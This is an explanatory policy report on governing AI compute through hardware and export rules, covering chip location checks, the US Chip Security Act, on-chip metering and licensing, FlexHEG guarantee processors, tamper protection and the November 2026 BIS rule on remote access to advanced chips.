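In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a study of the options by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It found that signal timing and physical inspection were the two best methods. A companion cost-benefit analysis found signal timing more cost-effective. CSET concluded that the most effective system would probably use timing for most checks and add a few inspections.

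Combining timing checks with inspections works because the checks narrow down which sites to visit. Suppose 10 out of 500 data centres have diverted their chips. If inspectors pick 25 sites at random, they have about a 40 percent chance of visiting any of the ten. But if timing checks clear 470 sites and leave 30 doubtful ones that include all ten, the same 25 visits would reach about eight of them. The benefit depends on honest operators answering the timing checks reliably, because every false alarm uses up a visit.

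In 2024, Brass and Aarne estimated that a basic, software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is very little compared with the value of the chips. Protecting keys from a laboratory attack, however, would require hardware changes.

### The Chip Security Act

Eight members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original Senate bill as covering chips in category 3A090 and computers in the related category 4A090.

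Eastland reports that the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location or monitoring the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they had credible information that a chip had been diverted. According to Asianet Newsable, the department would have to study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

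The Act lets chipmakers use methods other than signal timing. FAI's *The Chip Security Act* explains that they could choose any feasible mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, and might be able to use on-site inspections instead. The Argentine news site Infobae, relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, lists sworn company statements among the permitted options. This flexibility helps companies whose customers work offline, but it could also weaken the law. If the Commerce Department accepted sworn statements alone, a dishonest buyer would face little more scrutiny than today.

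ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that electronic location checks will become the main method. GeoComply sells such checks, so it would benefit if they did. Much will depend on the department's regulations. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that an early plan by Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, gave the department six months to write them.

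The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act in March 2026. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that by November the Act was also in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The House had passed its own defence bill in July by 219 votes to 206. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the Act to the compromise text. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed.

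As of 4 December 2026, the Act was not yet law, and congressional leaders had yet to release the compromise text. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that both chambers must still approve the compromise before it goes to the president. Approval looks likely, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### The dispute over feasibility

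The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman's opinion article in Townhall.

Foster gives a different account of NVIDIA's view. He told *MIT Technology Review* that when he discussed the technical details with the company's representatives, they said of course they could do it. According to Infobae, Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. As a sponsor of the bill, Foster has an interest in showing that it is practical, and the SIA has an interest in avoiding new obligations for its members.

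The engineering evidence supports Foster on the basic question of whether chips can be located. Avellar and co-authors report that a rudimentary version of signal timing has already worked on H100s. Reuters' sources said Google tracks the AI chips in its own data centres. A former Intel firmware engineer quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* expected adding location verification to be a fairly modest change, because the chips already have communication hardware and NVIDIA would only need to issue a firmware update.

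NVIDIA has since built software that provides much of what is needed to check where chips are. In December 2025 TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated the software, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers. It became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers that reads data about the chips and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says that Fleet Intelligence works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, and includes cryptographic attestation for Blackwell and Rubin.

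The program was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to be much use against smuggling, because smugglers could decline to install it. NVIDIA later required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, NVIDIA announced that all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the software.

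This decision is stronger evidence than Foster's recollection, because NVIDIA is unlikely to impose a tool on its customers that it thinks could not work. But the decision applies to customers who have something to lose by refusing. It doesn't show that the software works against an owner with the skill and money to deceive it, so the SIA's description of it as "untested" is still fair in that respect.

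The coverage is also limited, at just over 100,000 GPUs according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. At NVIDIA's planning ratio, that many Rubin chips would fit in one 250 MW data centre. NVIDIA also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it hasn't disclosed any penalties or said when the requirement will start.

### Security, privacy and trade

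Hoefer argues that any tracking system would become a target for attackers, who could falsify its results or use it to find sensitive sites. The risk depends on the design. A timing check only requires a chip that can sign a number, and gives the landmark no control over the chip. Fleet Intelligence sends more data, including how heavily each GPU is working, but Jacobs notes that its code is open for inspection and that it can't switch a chip off. The Chip Security Act doesn't require remote disabling either, although Foster plans a stricter bill on licensing chips.

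China's government has raised the same concern about American chips. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator questioned NVIDIA over "serious security issues" with the H20. In a statement quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said that US AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. NVIDIA denies that its chips have backdoors, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get in. Months later, NVIDIA had still not released its tracking software, which it intended first for Blackwell chips, whereas the H20 belongs to the older Hopper generation. That makes the claim about tracking less plausible, but it doesn't prove that the H20 has no hidden functions.

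The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds to privacy concerns by saying that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This may not reassure a foreign customer, since the company holding the data is American and subject to American law. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a more private design in which the chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself, works out its own position and then proves only that it is in a permitted area.

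The trade objection is that customers will avoid chips that report to an American company. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that NVIDIA regards tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem, because both reduce trust overseas. The former congressman writing in Townhall compares the bill with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

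The satellite precedent is relevant, but the Huawei figures are weak evidence of how customers respond to tracking. Those sales were in China, where US controls and the Chinese government's own restrictions already limit American chips. Customers elsewhere who want to leave NVIDIA need a supplier with enough comparable chips, and Huawei can't yet offer that while SMIC's advanced capacity is so limited. The neoclouds that now have to install Fleet Intelligence will be a more direct test, because they can accept tracking or buy from someone else.

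## Making chips measure, license or refuse work

A location check can show that a chip has left Singapore, but it doesn't record what the chip computed there or stop the chip from working elsewhere. Researchers have therefore proposed mechanisms inside the chip or its server that would count the chip's operations, require an expiring licence, limit how many chips can connect, or check the work against agreed rules. These mechanisms all depend on a few security components that some AI chips already contain.

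### The parts they share

A root of trust is a small protected circuit that holds a secret key. The manufacturer writes the key into the chip during production. Other parts of the chip can send the circuit a message to sign, but they can't read the key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to forge one.

Secure start-up uses signatures to control which firmware a chip runs. Firmware is the built-in software that operates the chip at the lowest level. When the power comes on, unchangeable code checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware. If anyone has altered the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the chip doesn't start.

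Attestation lets an outsider check the result remotely. As in a location check, the outsider sends the chip a new random number. The chip calculates a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of the firmware it has loaded, and the root of trust signs the number and the hash together. The outsider then compares the hash with that of the approved firmware.

A successful check shows that a genuine chip loaded approved firmware, but the firmware may still have flaws, and the check doesn't reveal what the chip is being used for.

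The H100 has all three features as part of NVIDIA's confidential computing, which protects a customer's code and data from the cloud company that owns the machine. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the main limitation is that this protection has covered only work on a single GPU. NVIDIA now advertises it for a whole 72-GPU Rubin rack, but a large training run uses thousands of chips.

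The remaining component is protection against tampering, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* divides into grades. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has attacked it, as a broken seal would. Tamper-resistant hardware makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, and tamper-proof hardware would defeat every attacker who matters. A device can also respond to an attack, for example by erasing its secret key if someone opens the case.

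### Metering

A meter counts the chip's operations and signs the total, so the owner can't alter the figure on its way to a regulator. This would fill a gap in laws such as the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but leaves regulators to rely on the developers' own figures.

The meter can measure other things instead of counting operations directly. Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed alternatives in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), including energy use, running time and data moved to and from memory. James Petrie, a co-author of *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, prefers clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, because they are fairly easy to count and harder to falsify.

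Counting clock cycles gives only an upper limit on the work a chip has done. At its peak, an H100 performs about 540,000 16-bit operations per cycle. At the 30 percent utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assumed, multiplying the cycles by that peak gives more than three times the true total. A regulator who relied on cycles alone could conclude that a developer had passed a threshold when the real total was well below it.

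The cheapest meter would use counters that the chip already has. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the H100 tracks operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power, but engineers designed these counters to find faults, and firmware can access them. They would therefore work better with a cooperative cloud company than with a hostile owner. Petrie has proposed a more secure design, with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling an essential circuit. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the H100's total. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 40,000 is a tight limit if each block must also withstand physical attacks.

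To work out the size of a training run, a regulator needs accurate readings from the chips and also has to know which chips worked together and on which job. An owner could submit readings from only half the chips involved, and one chip may work on several jobs in a day.

### Licences that run out

A licence turns the meter into a limit. The scheme has five steps:

1. The chip's owner applies to a licence provider, such as a government agency.
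2. The provider issues a digital licence for a certain amount of work and signs it. The licence names one chip and carries a serial number.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its unchangeable memory. It also checks that the licence names the right chip and has a higher serial number than the last one, so that the owner can't copy a licence or use it twice.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works.
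5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops until the owner supplies a new licence.

Kulp and colleagues call this offline licensing. The licence is a small file, so a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet could still load one by hand. In their version, a GPU without a valid licence runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. Someone who diverted 10,000 such chips would have the equivalent of 100 once the licences ran out. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, in which Intel's customers bought licences to unlock extra functions in processors they already owned.

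Licences that cover less work let the provider stop a training run sooner, but they must be renewed more often. Suppose each licence covers 30 days of running time. Ten thousand H100s at 30 percent utilisation perform about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 13 rounds of licences. The provider could end the run by refusing any renewal, but the developer might have up to a month of computation left. One-day licences would shorten that to a day, but the provider would have to issue 10,000 licences daily, and a breakdown at its office could halt the whole cluster.

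Licensing is simpler than designing a chip to recognise forbidden work, because the licence provider doesn't need to understand the program. For the same reason, a company could use a licence it obtained for weather forecasting to run a language model.

### Limits on connections

Large training runs need fast links between many chips, so a rule could limit the links without slowing the chips themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes two ways to do this.

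In a fixed set, chips are grouped in advance into a pod. They exchange data at full speed within the pod but have only a slow connection to anything outside it. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every chip that tries to connect and accepts only up to a maximum number. Only an authority such as a regulator can change that maximum.

Encryption could enforce either limit. Chips would encrypt the data they send, and only chips with the right key could read it. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt its PCIe traffic, though NVLink would need its own. AI developers have another reason to want this, since it helps protect a model's weights from theft. Repairs complicate this because chips in large clusters fail regularly, and technicians have to be able to replace a chip in a pod without also being able to enlarge the pod.

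One proposal, which originated in a BIS request for comments, would limit data transfer outside the pod to less than 1 GB per second. At that speed, the 140 GB of corrections for a 70-billion-parameter model would take over two minutes to send, compared with a third of a second over an H100's NVLink. A training run that combines corrections after every step would become extremely slow because it would face this delay each time.

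Newer training methods combine corrections from different machines much less often. The developers of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on machines on several continents, did so only once every 38 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, the model's corrections would take 20 seconds to send over a 1 GB per second link, less than 1 percent of that interval. Nobody has shown that such methods can keep up with the largest training runs, but their progress seriously weakens any rule on links. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates limits inside the chip as speculative and reports no published analysis of what speed would prevent frontier training without affecting legitimate scientific computing.

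### A second processor that checks the first

Meters, licences and connection limits each apply a fairly simple rule. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would let an authority apply more complicated rules and change them after the chip is sold. The main description of FlexHEGs is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which the British government's research agency ARIA commissioned.

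A FlexHEG device holds the AI chip, its memory and an extra "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Every instruction and piece of data going to or from the AI chip passes within reach of the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign it. In a training run, the system could count operations as follows:

1. The guarantee processor counts the operations that went into a partial result, such as a set of corrections.
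2. It attaches a signed receipt to the result before the data leaves the enclosure.
3. The guarantee processor on the receiving chip checks the receipt and adds the new operations, without counting any of them twice.
4. At the end, the devices combine the receipts into one statement about the finished model.

If three groups of chips contributed 2 × 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵. The statement to the regulator could include only the fact that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which would keep the exact figure and the model's design private. Receipts could also record fingerprints of the training data, so an auditor could later confirm which data the developer used.

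Receipts can also help show that something didn't happen. Suppose a data centre's chips could have done 100 units of work in a month, and the operator has receipts for 97 units of weather simulation and idle time. A secret training run could have used at most 3 units. This works only if the regulator knows about every chip, so it again requires an inventory.

The owner or an authority could use the device only to prove claims, without blocking anything. Alternatively, the firmware could enforce rules, for example by halting a very large training run unless particular safety tests had been done. The guarantee processor might require an update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. Several governments might have to sign each update.

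Such devices cannot enforce some rules, because a processor's instructions don't show what the work is for, even if the processor can read all of them. A program that searches software for security holes runs the same way whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. Safety is also hard to define precisely enough for an automatic test, particularly if the developer tries to cheat.

The researcher David Dalrymple, who originated the concept, imagined a device that would check everything itself and never report to an authority. Its rules would also limit what later rules could demand. The report, which he co-wrote, concludes that at least the first versions probably can't achieve this. No one could justify so much trust in an unproven device, so inspectors would have to visit, and they would need a list of owners and locations. Even in this more modest version, the physical security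 could take several years to develop, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

### NVIDIA's mining limiter

NVIDIA has already sold a chip designed to limit one kind of work, although the purpose was commercial. In early 2021 gamers couldn't find graphics cards, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. On 25 February NVIDIA released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected calculations characteristic of Ethereum mining and roughly halved the card's mining speed. A company representative said that a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and its firmware would stop anyone from removing the limit.

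The limiter on the first cards worked for about three weeks. NVIDIA began selling revised cards that spring, and their limiter lasted longer. By August 2021 miners were getting about 70 percent of full speed from them, and by May 2022 they were getting full speed. Four months later Ethereum stopped using mining, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

Ethereum mining should have been easy to restrict because it is a single published algorithm that hardly changes. AI developers, by contrast, revise their methods constantly and use much of the same mathematics as other scientists. The limiter's failure is therefore strong evidence against chips that try to recognise and refuse AI training. It also fits Doctorow's account of copy protection, since a software bypass spreads easily to everyone.

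The NVIDIA case is weaker evidence against licences or meters. A licensed chip doesn't have to recognise any workload, and its designers could put the licence check in protected circuits with a different key for each chip. NVIDIA was also trying to protect the supply of gaming cards, which hardly justified the expense of defending each card against laboratory attacks.

### How ready the mechanisms are

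*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026 by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, compares the proposals. Ansari reviewed the policy and engineering literature from 2022 to 2026 and merged overlapping ideas into 20 mechanisms, with seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Several, such as export controls, need no change to the chip. Ansari rated the mechanisms on a scale adapted from engineering's technology readiness levels and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

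| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Location checks in software, chip registries, customer identity checks |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Metering on the chip, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches |
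| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs, connection limits in the chip |

Some mechanisms have more than one rating. A government could adopt licensing as a reporting duty now, for example, but licensing that the chip itself enforces still requires research.

Ansari then considered which mechanisms would suit national regulation, agreements between two states, multilateral treaties and self-regulation by companies. A national regulator can do a lot with billing records and the power to close cloud accounts. Rival states can't rely on each other's companies to share those records or close accounts. The mechanisms that would help them most include metering on the chip, off-switches, FlexHEGs and proof of training, a set of records that lets an inspector confirm how a developer trained a model. All four are still in research.

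The mismatch is only partial, because physical inspection and power monitoring also score highly for treaties and are available today. But inspectors can't watch every site continuously, and a power meter can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to enter use. If the work had started in April 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Governments have the power to impose such features because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and the taxonomy expects that concentration to last until about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. Those last two dates are rough guesses, but they suggest that a slow start could make the effort pointless.

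The ratings are also the judgement of one author, Ansari, who didn't survey experts or test any hardware. Secret work by companies or governments may be further ahead. Two earlier studies provide context for the ratings. Kulp and colleagues at RAND looked more narrowly for features that might justify exempting some AI chips from the export controls in categories 3A090 and 4A090. They concentrated on offline licensing and fixed sets, and built on functions that the H100 already had. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* came out of an August 2024 workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

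The studies differ most on where to put the effort. Ansari gives priority to metering, proof of training, FlexHEGs and licensing in hardware, some of which need new chip designs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* considers major design changes less promising because they take years to reach production, and places more value on methods that work on existing chips. All three agree that protection against an owner with physical access needs more research. Their agreement counts for less because Gabriel Kulp co-wrote both earlier studies and Ansari relies on the RAND paper for many technical details.

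### When the owner has the chip

Confidential computing protects a cloud customer from other customers and from the cloud company, but a governance mechanism has to protect the chip from its owner, who can keep it in a laboratory for years. A meter or licence works only if the chip's key stays secret and the owner cannot skip the check or wind back the meter. The protection also has to last while the chip is switched off, including in transit.

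Reviewers don't think anyone has shown that AI chips can resist tampering. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*, most research on tampering concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must release heat while still keeping attackers out. Researchers still have to test whether the security features in current chips would withstand owners with a strong reason to attack them, which may be difficult without the manufacturers' help.

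False alarms are a further problem. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 enclosures, and each wrongly detects an attack once every ten years. The cluster would have a false alarm about every nine hours, and each one could interrupt a training run if it erased a chip's memory. Operators would need either extremely reliable sensors or a milder response.

How strong the protection must be depends on the attacker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes companies that want to avoid a rule, well-funded groups outside government, and states. Signed firmware and secure start-up should stop most companies. A state can defeat almost any protection on a single chip, but probably not on thousands. A hidden flaw that a state's agents introduced during design or manufacturing would be more serious, because every chip from that production run would contain it.

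The taxonomy therefore recommends tamper evidence as the standard for treaties, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. A state could still break into its own chips, but it would risk leaving traces for inspectors to find. Tamper evidence is a more realistic aim than tamper-proof hardware, but it only helps where inspectors can visit, so it doesn't address smuggled chips in an unknown building.

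Chips already in use are a separate problem, because a firmware update can't add a protected meter or an enclosure, and the owner may refuse to install the update. Each month of delay adds more chips without the new features, though these chips will matter less as faster ones replace them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* assumes a working life of about three years, but an owner who can't buy new chips has reason to keep the old ones longer. For existing data centres, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests research into seals and cameras that would reveal tampering without any change to the chip.

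### Backdoors and control of the keys

A chip that stops working without a licence gives power to whoever issues the licences. NVIDIA rejected such controls in August 2025, days after the Chinese regulator's complaint about the H20. David Reber, the company's chief security officer, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors."

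Reber mainly argues that a built-in control creates a single point of failure. Hospitals and air-traffic systems also use NVIDIA's chips, and a hacker who gained access to a kill switch could disable them. He cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while still letting the government read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the public never widely adopted it. Reber accepts features such as remote wiping on a phone because the user chooses them and stays in control.

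The argument is strongest against secret controls, but most of the proposals are public, so an owner would know about a licence requirement before buying the chip. A licence check also doesn't have to reveal any data, unlike hidden access of the Clipper kind. But even a public scheme has a single point of failure in the licence provider. If criminals stole the provider's signing key, they could issue licences to anyone, and if they shut the provider down, every chip that depended on it would eventually stop. Exempting medical equipment, gaming cards and small systems would limit the damage, but not for a company whose business runs on a large cluster.

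NVIDIA's own products don't fit Reber's position perfectly. The mining limiter placed a restriction on cards that owners weren't supposed to be able to change, though NVIDIA announced it in advance. Fleet Intelligence can't switch off a chip, but it is no longer entirely optional now that foreign neoclouds have to install it. The company seems to object much more to disabling chips than to tracking them.

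The concern about concentrated power would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. A government could use licences to favour its allies, suppress research or punish a company that criticised it. Most of the important chip designers are American, so other countries would depend on decisions made in Washington. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this as a political obstacle that better engineering can't remove.

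Supporters of FlexHEGs have two main replies. The first is to publish the designs, so that experts from rival countries can search them for hidden functions. Engineers could base the guarantee processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for roots of trust. Published designs can't show whether the factory followed them, so inspectors would also have to take apart a sample of finished chips and monitor production.

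The other reply is to share control of the keys. Suppose five governments each hold one key, and a licence needs three signatures. No government could then issue a licence alone, and none could block a licence if three others agreed. If all five had to sign, any of them could stop every chip by refusing. A majority rule protects better than unanimity against one hostile government, but it doesn't help a country that the other four want to exclude. It also doesn't settle what happens if the governments can't agree and the licences run out. Nobody has produced a detailed design for such an arrangement.

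A FlexHEG that only verifies claims avoids much of this problem because it can't block work. Governments would have to deal with violations by other means, such as sanctions. They could still pressure owners into revealing more than they wanted to.

The licensing plan under discussion in Congress does not include shared control. Bill Foster wants AI chips to check whether they are properly licensed under US export rules. HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* calls this a kind of kill switch, because a chip that had evaded the controls would not start up. The check would make smuggling much less profitable if buyers in China couldn't disable it. It would also give foreign customers a concrete reason to fear the remote control that NVIDIA says its chips don't have.

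Foster's party, the Democrats, will soon have more influence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with a margin of at least 259 to 173 in the House, and that tighter chip controls have support from both parties. But the Democrats can't override a presidential veto on their own, and support for tracking chips doesn't necessarily extend to disabling them. If a licensing requirement became law, it would mainly affect chips made after manufacturers had changed their designs.

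## Limiting clusters and data centres

Protected meters and licences inside chips are still years away, but governments can already regulate the clusters and data centres that use existing chips. On 19 November 2026, the United States began to restrict how much computing power data centres abroad can provide to Chinese companies. The limit depends on the combined speed of the chips and on who uses them.

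### Where frontier training starts to look different

A single H100 can be used for almost anything, so frontier training is recognisable only when many chips work together. It uses thousands of AI chips for weeks or months, connected by a network fast enough to combine their corrections to the model after every step. A hospital or university department rarely needs more than a few hundred such chips for one task.

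Some work other than training AI models also needs clusters of this size. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, has more than 44,000 accelerators. Popular chatbots and social media feeds fill large data centres, though their operators can divide the work among sites. A rule on clusters will therefore cover some machines that train no AI models, but their owners are few enough for an official to contact each one.

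A regulator can limit four properties of a cluster:

| Limit | Effect | Main way around it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total performance | Sets a minimum time for a training run | Run for longer | Count the chips |
| Network speed | Slows training much more than inference | Exchange corrections less often | Inspect switches and cables |
| Electrical power | Caps the number of chips on a site | Use more efficient chips | Read the meter |
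| Access | Keeps particular users off the machines | Rent through another company | Examine the provider's records |

Network speed is hard to use as the only threshold. A connection of 100 gigabits per second (12.5 GB per second) needs about 11 seconds to carry the 140 GB of corrections for a 70-billion-parameter model, which would badly slow a training run that sends them after every step. But 100-gigabit equipment is common in ordinary data centres, so a rule at that speed would cover many of them unless it also set a minimum size.

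A fixed power limit allows more computing performance as chips improve. A 10 MW site can power at most 8,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 127 million. The same site could power 4,000 Rubin GPUs, with a combined TPP of 560 million.

### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

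The order required reports but didn't limit what owners did with their clusters. It also didn't specify a number format for its threshold, which equals about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, or half as many with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site in the world had 80,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024, so even its owner could have argued, counting in 16-bit numbers, that it fell below the threshold. With Rubin GPUs and 8-bit numbers, about 5,700 chips would reach it.

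The reporting duty applied only to clusters housed in a single data centre, so an owner could avoid it by dividing a cluster between two sites. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the duty.

### The rule of November 2026

The new US rule responds to Chinese companies renting advanced AI chips abroad. US rules barred these companies from buying the most advanced chips, but seemed to let them use the same chips remotely in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while data centres there sold computing power to China. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS now treats such remote access as a form of diversion, with the same risks as shipping the chips to China.

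The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, because another executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Its central provision is an end-use control, which depends on what an item is for and who will use it as well as on what it is. A supplier needs a licence when four conditions are met:

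1. The items are AI chips in category 3A090, computers in category 4A090, or related products, software or technology. Loose high-bandwidth memory doesn't count.
2. They are going to a data centre outside the United States.
3. That data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved.
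4. The supplier knows this, or is aware of a high probability that it is true.

The embargoed group has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China.

Suppose a data centre in Osaka has 2,000 H100s. It rents 400 to the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Beijing and 400 to a Korean start-up that trains a model for a company in Shanghai. Both customers count, because the first has a Chinese parent and the second is working for a Chinese company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that the control covers customers who train or provide models for restricted companies. Together the 800 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 12.7 million, so anyone who wants to sell the data centre more AI chips needs a licence. The other 1,200 H100s don't affect the total.

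This calculation assumes that BIS adds the two customers together. The wording, "to or for companies", suggests that it does, but Katten describes the limit as applying to a single company. If each company had its own allowance, a data centre could serve several Chinese customers, each just below the limit.

The total also includes capacity at "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, these are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. This closes the gap in the 2023 order, but a cloud company's worldwide network could also count as one very large data centre. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest.

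The rule can apply to chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre starts to provide restricted access after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban.

Data centres that provided restricted access before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but much less so for one that plans to run its current machines until they wear out.

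### The exemption for recommender systems

The limit doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos in a social media feed. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. A Chinese social media company can therefore keep using any number of chips in foreign data centres for its feed.

The machines must be used only for this purpose, and a company relying on the exemption must file with BIS. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that systems containing generative models don't qualify.

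The exemption introduces the semantic gap into the rule, because a customer could use new software to switch the same GPUs from a recommender system to a language model. BIS therefore depends heavily on the customer's declaration, unless someone can check the workload.

### What 12 million TPP can do

BIS didn't translate its limit into hardware, but National Law Review did. Using a TPP of 15,832 for the H100, it takes 758 of them to exceed 12 million. Newer chips reach the limit in much smaller numbers:

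| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

The Rubin row uses the 8-bit speed from NVIDIA's specifications. A single 72-GPU rack stays below the limit, but two exceed it.

The amount of training the limit allows depends on the number of operations per second, which is the aggregate TPP divided by the bit length. With 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

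The answer changes a great deal with precision and with the size of the run:

| Training run | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers | 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 39 days | 19 days | 10 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 386 days | 193 days | 96 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 10.6 years | 5.3 years | 2.6 years |

These times assume 40 percent utilisation in every case and a chip whose speed doubles each time the bit length halves. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the times in the last column require a newer chip such as the B200. Training with 4-bit numbers is also harder, because rounding errors can spoil the result.

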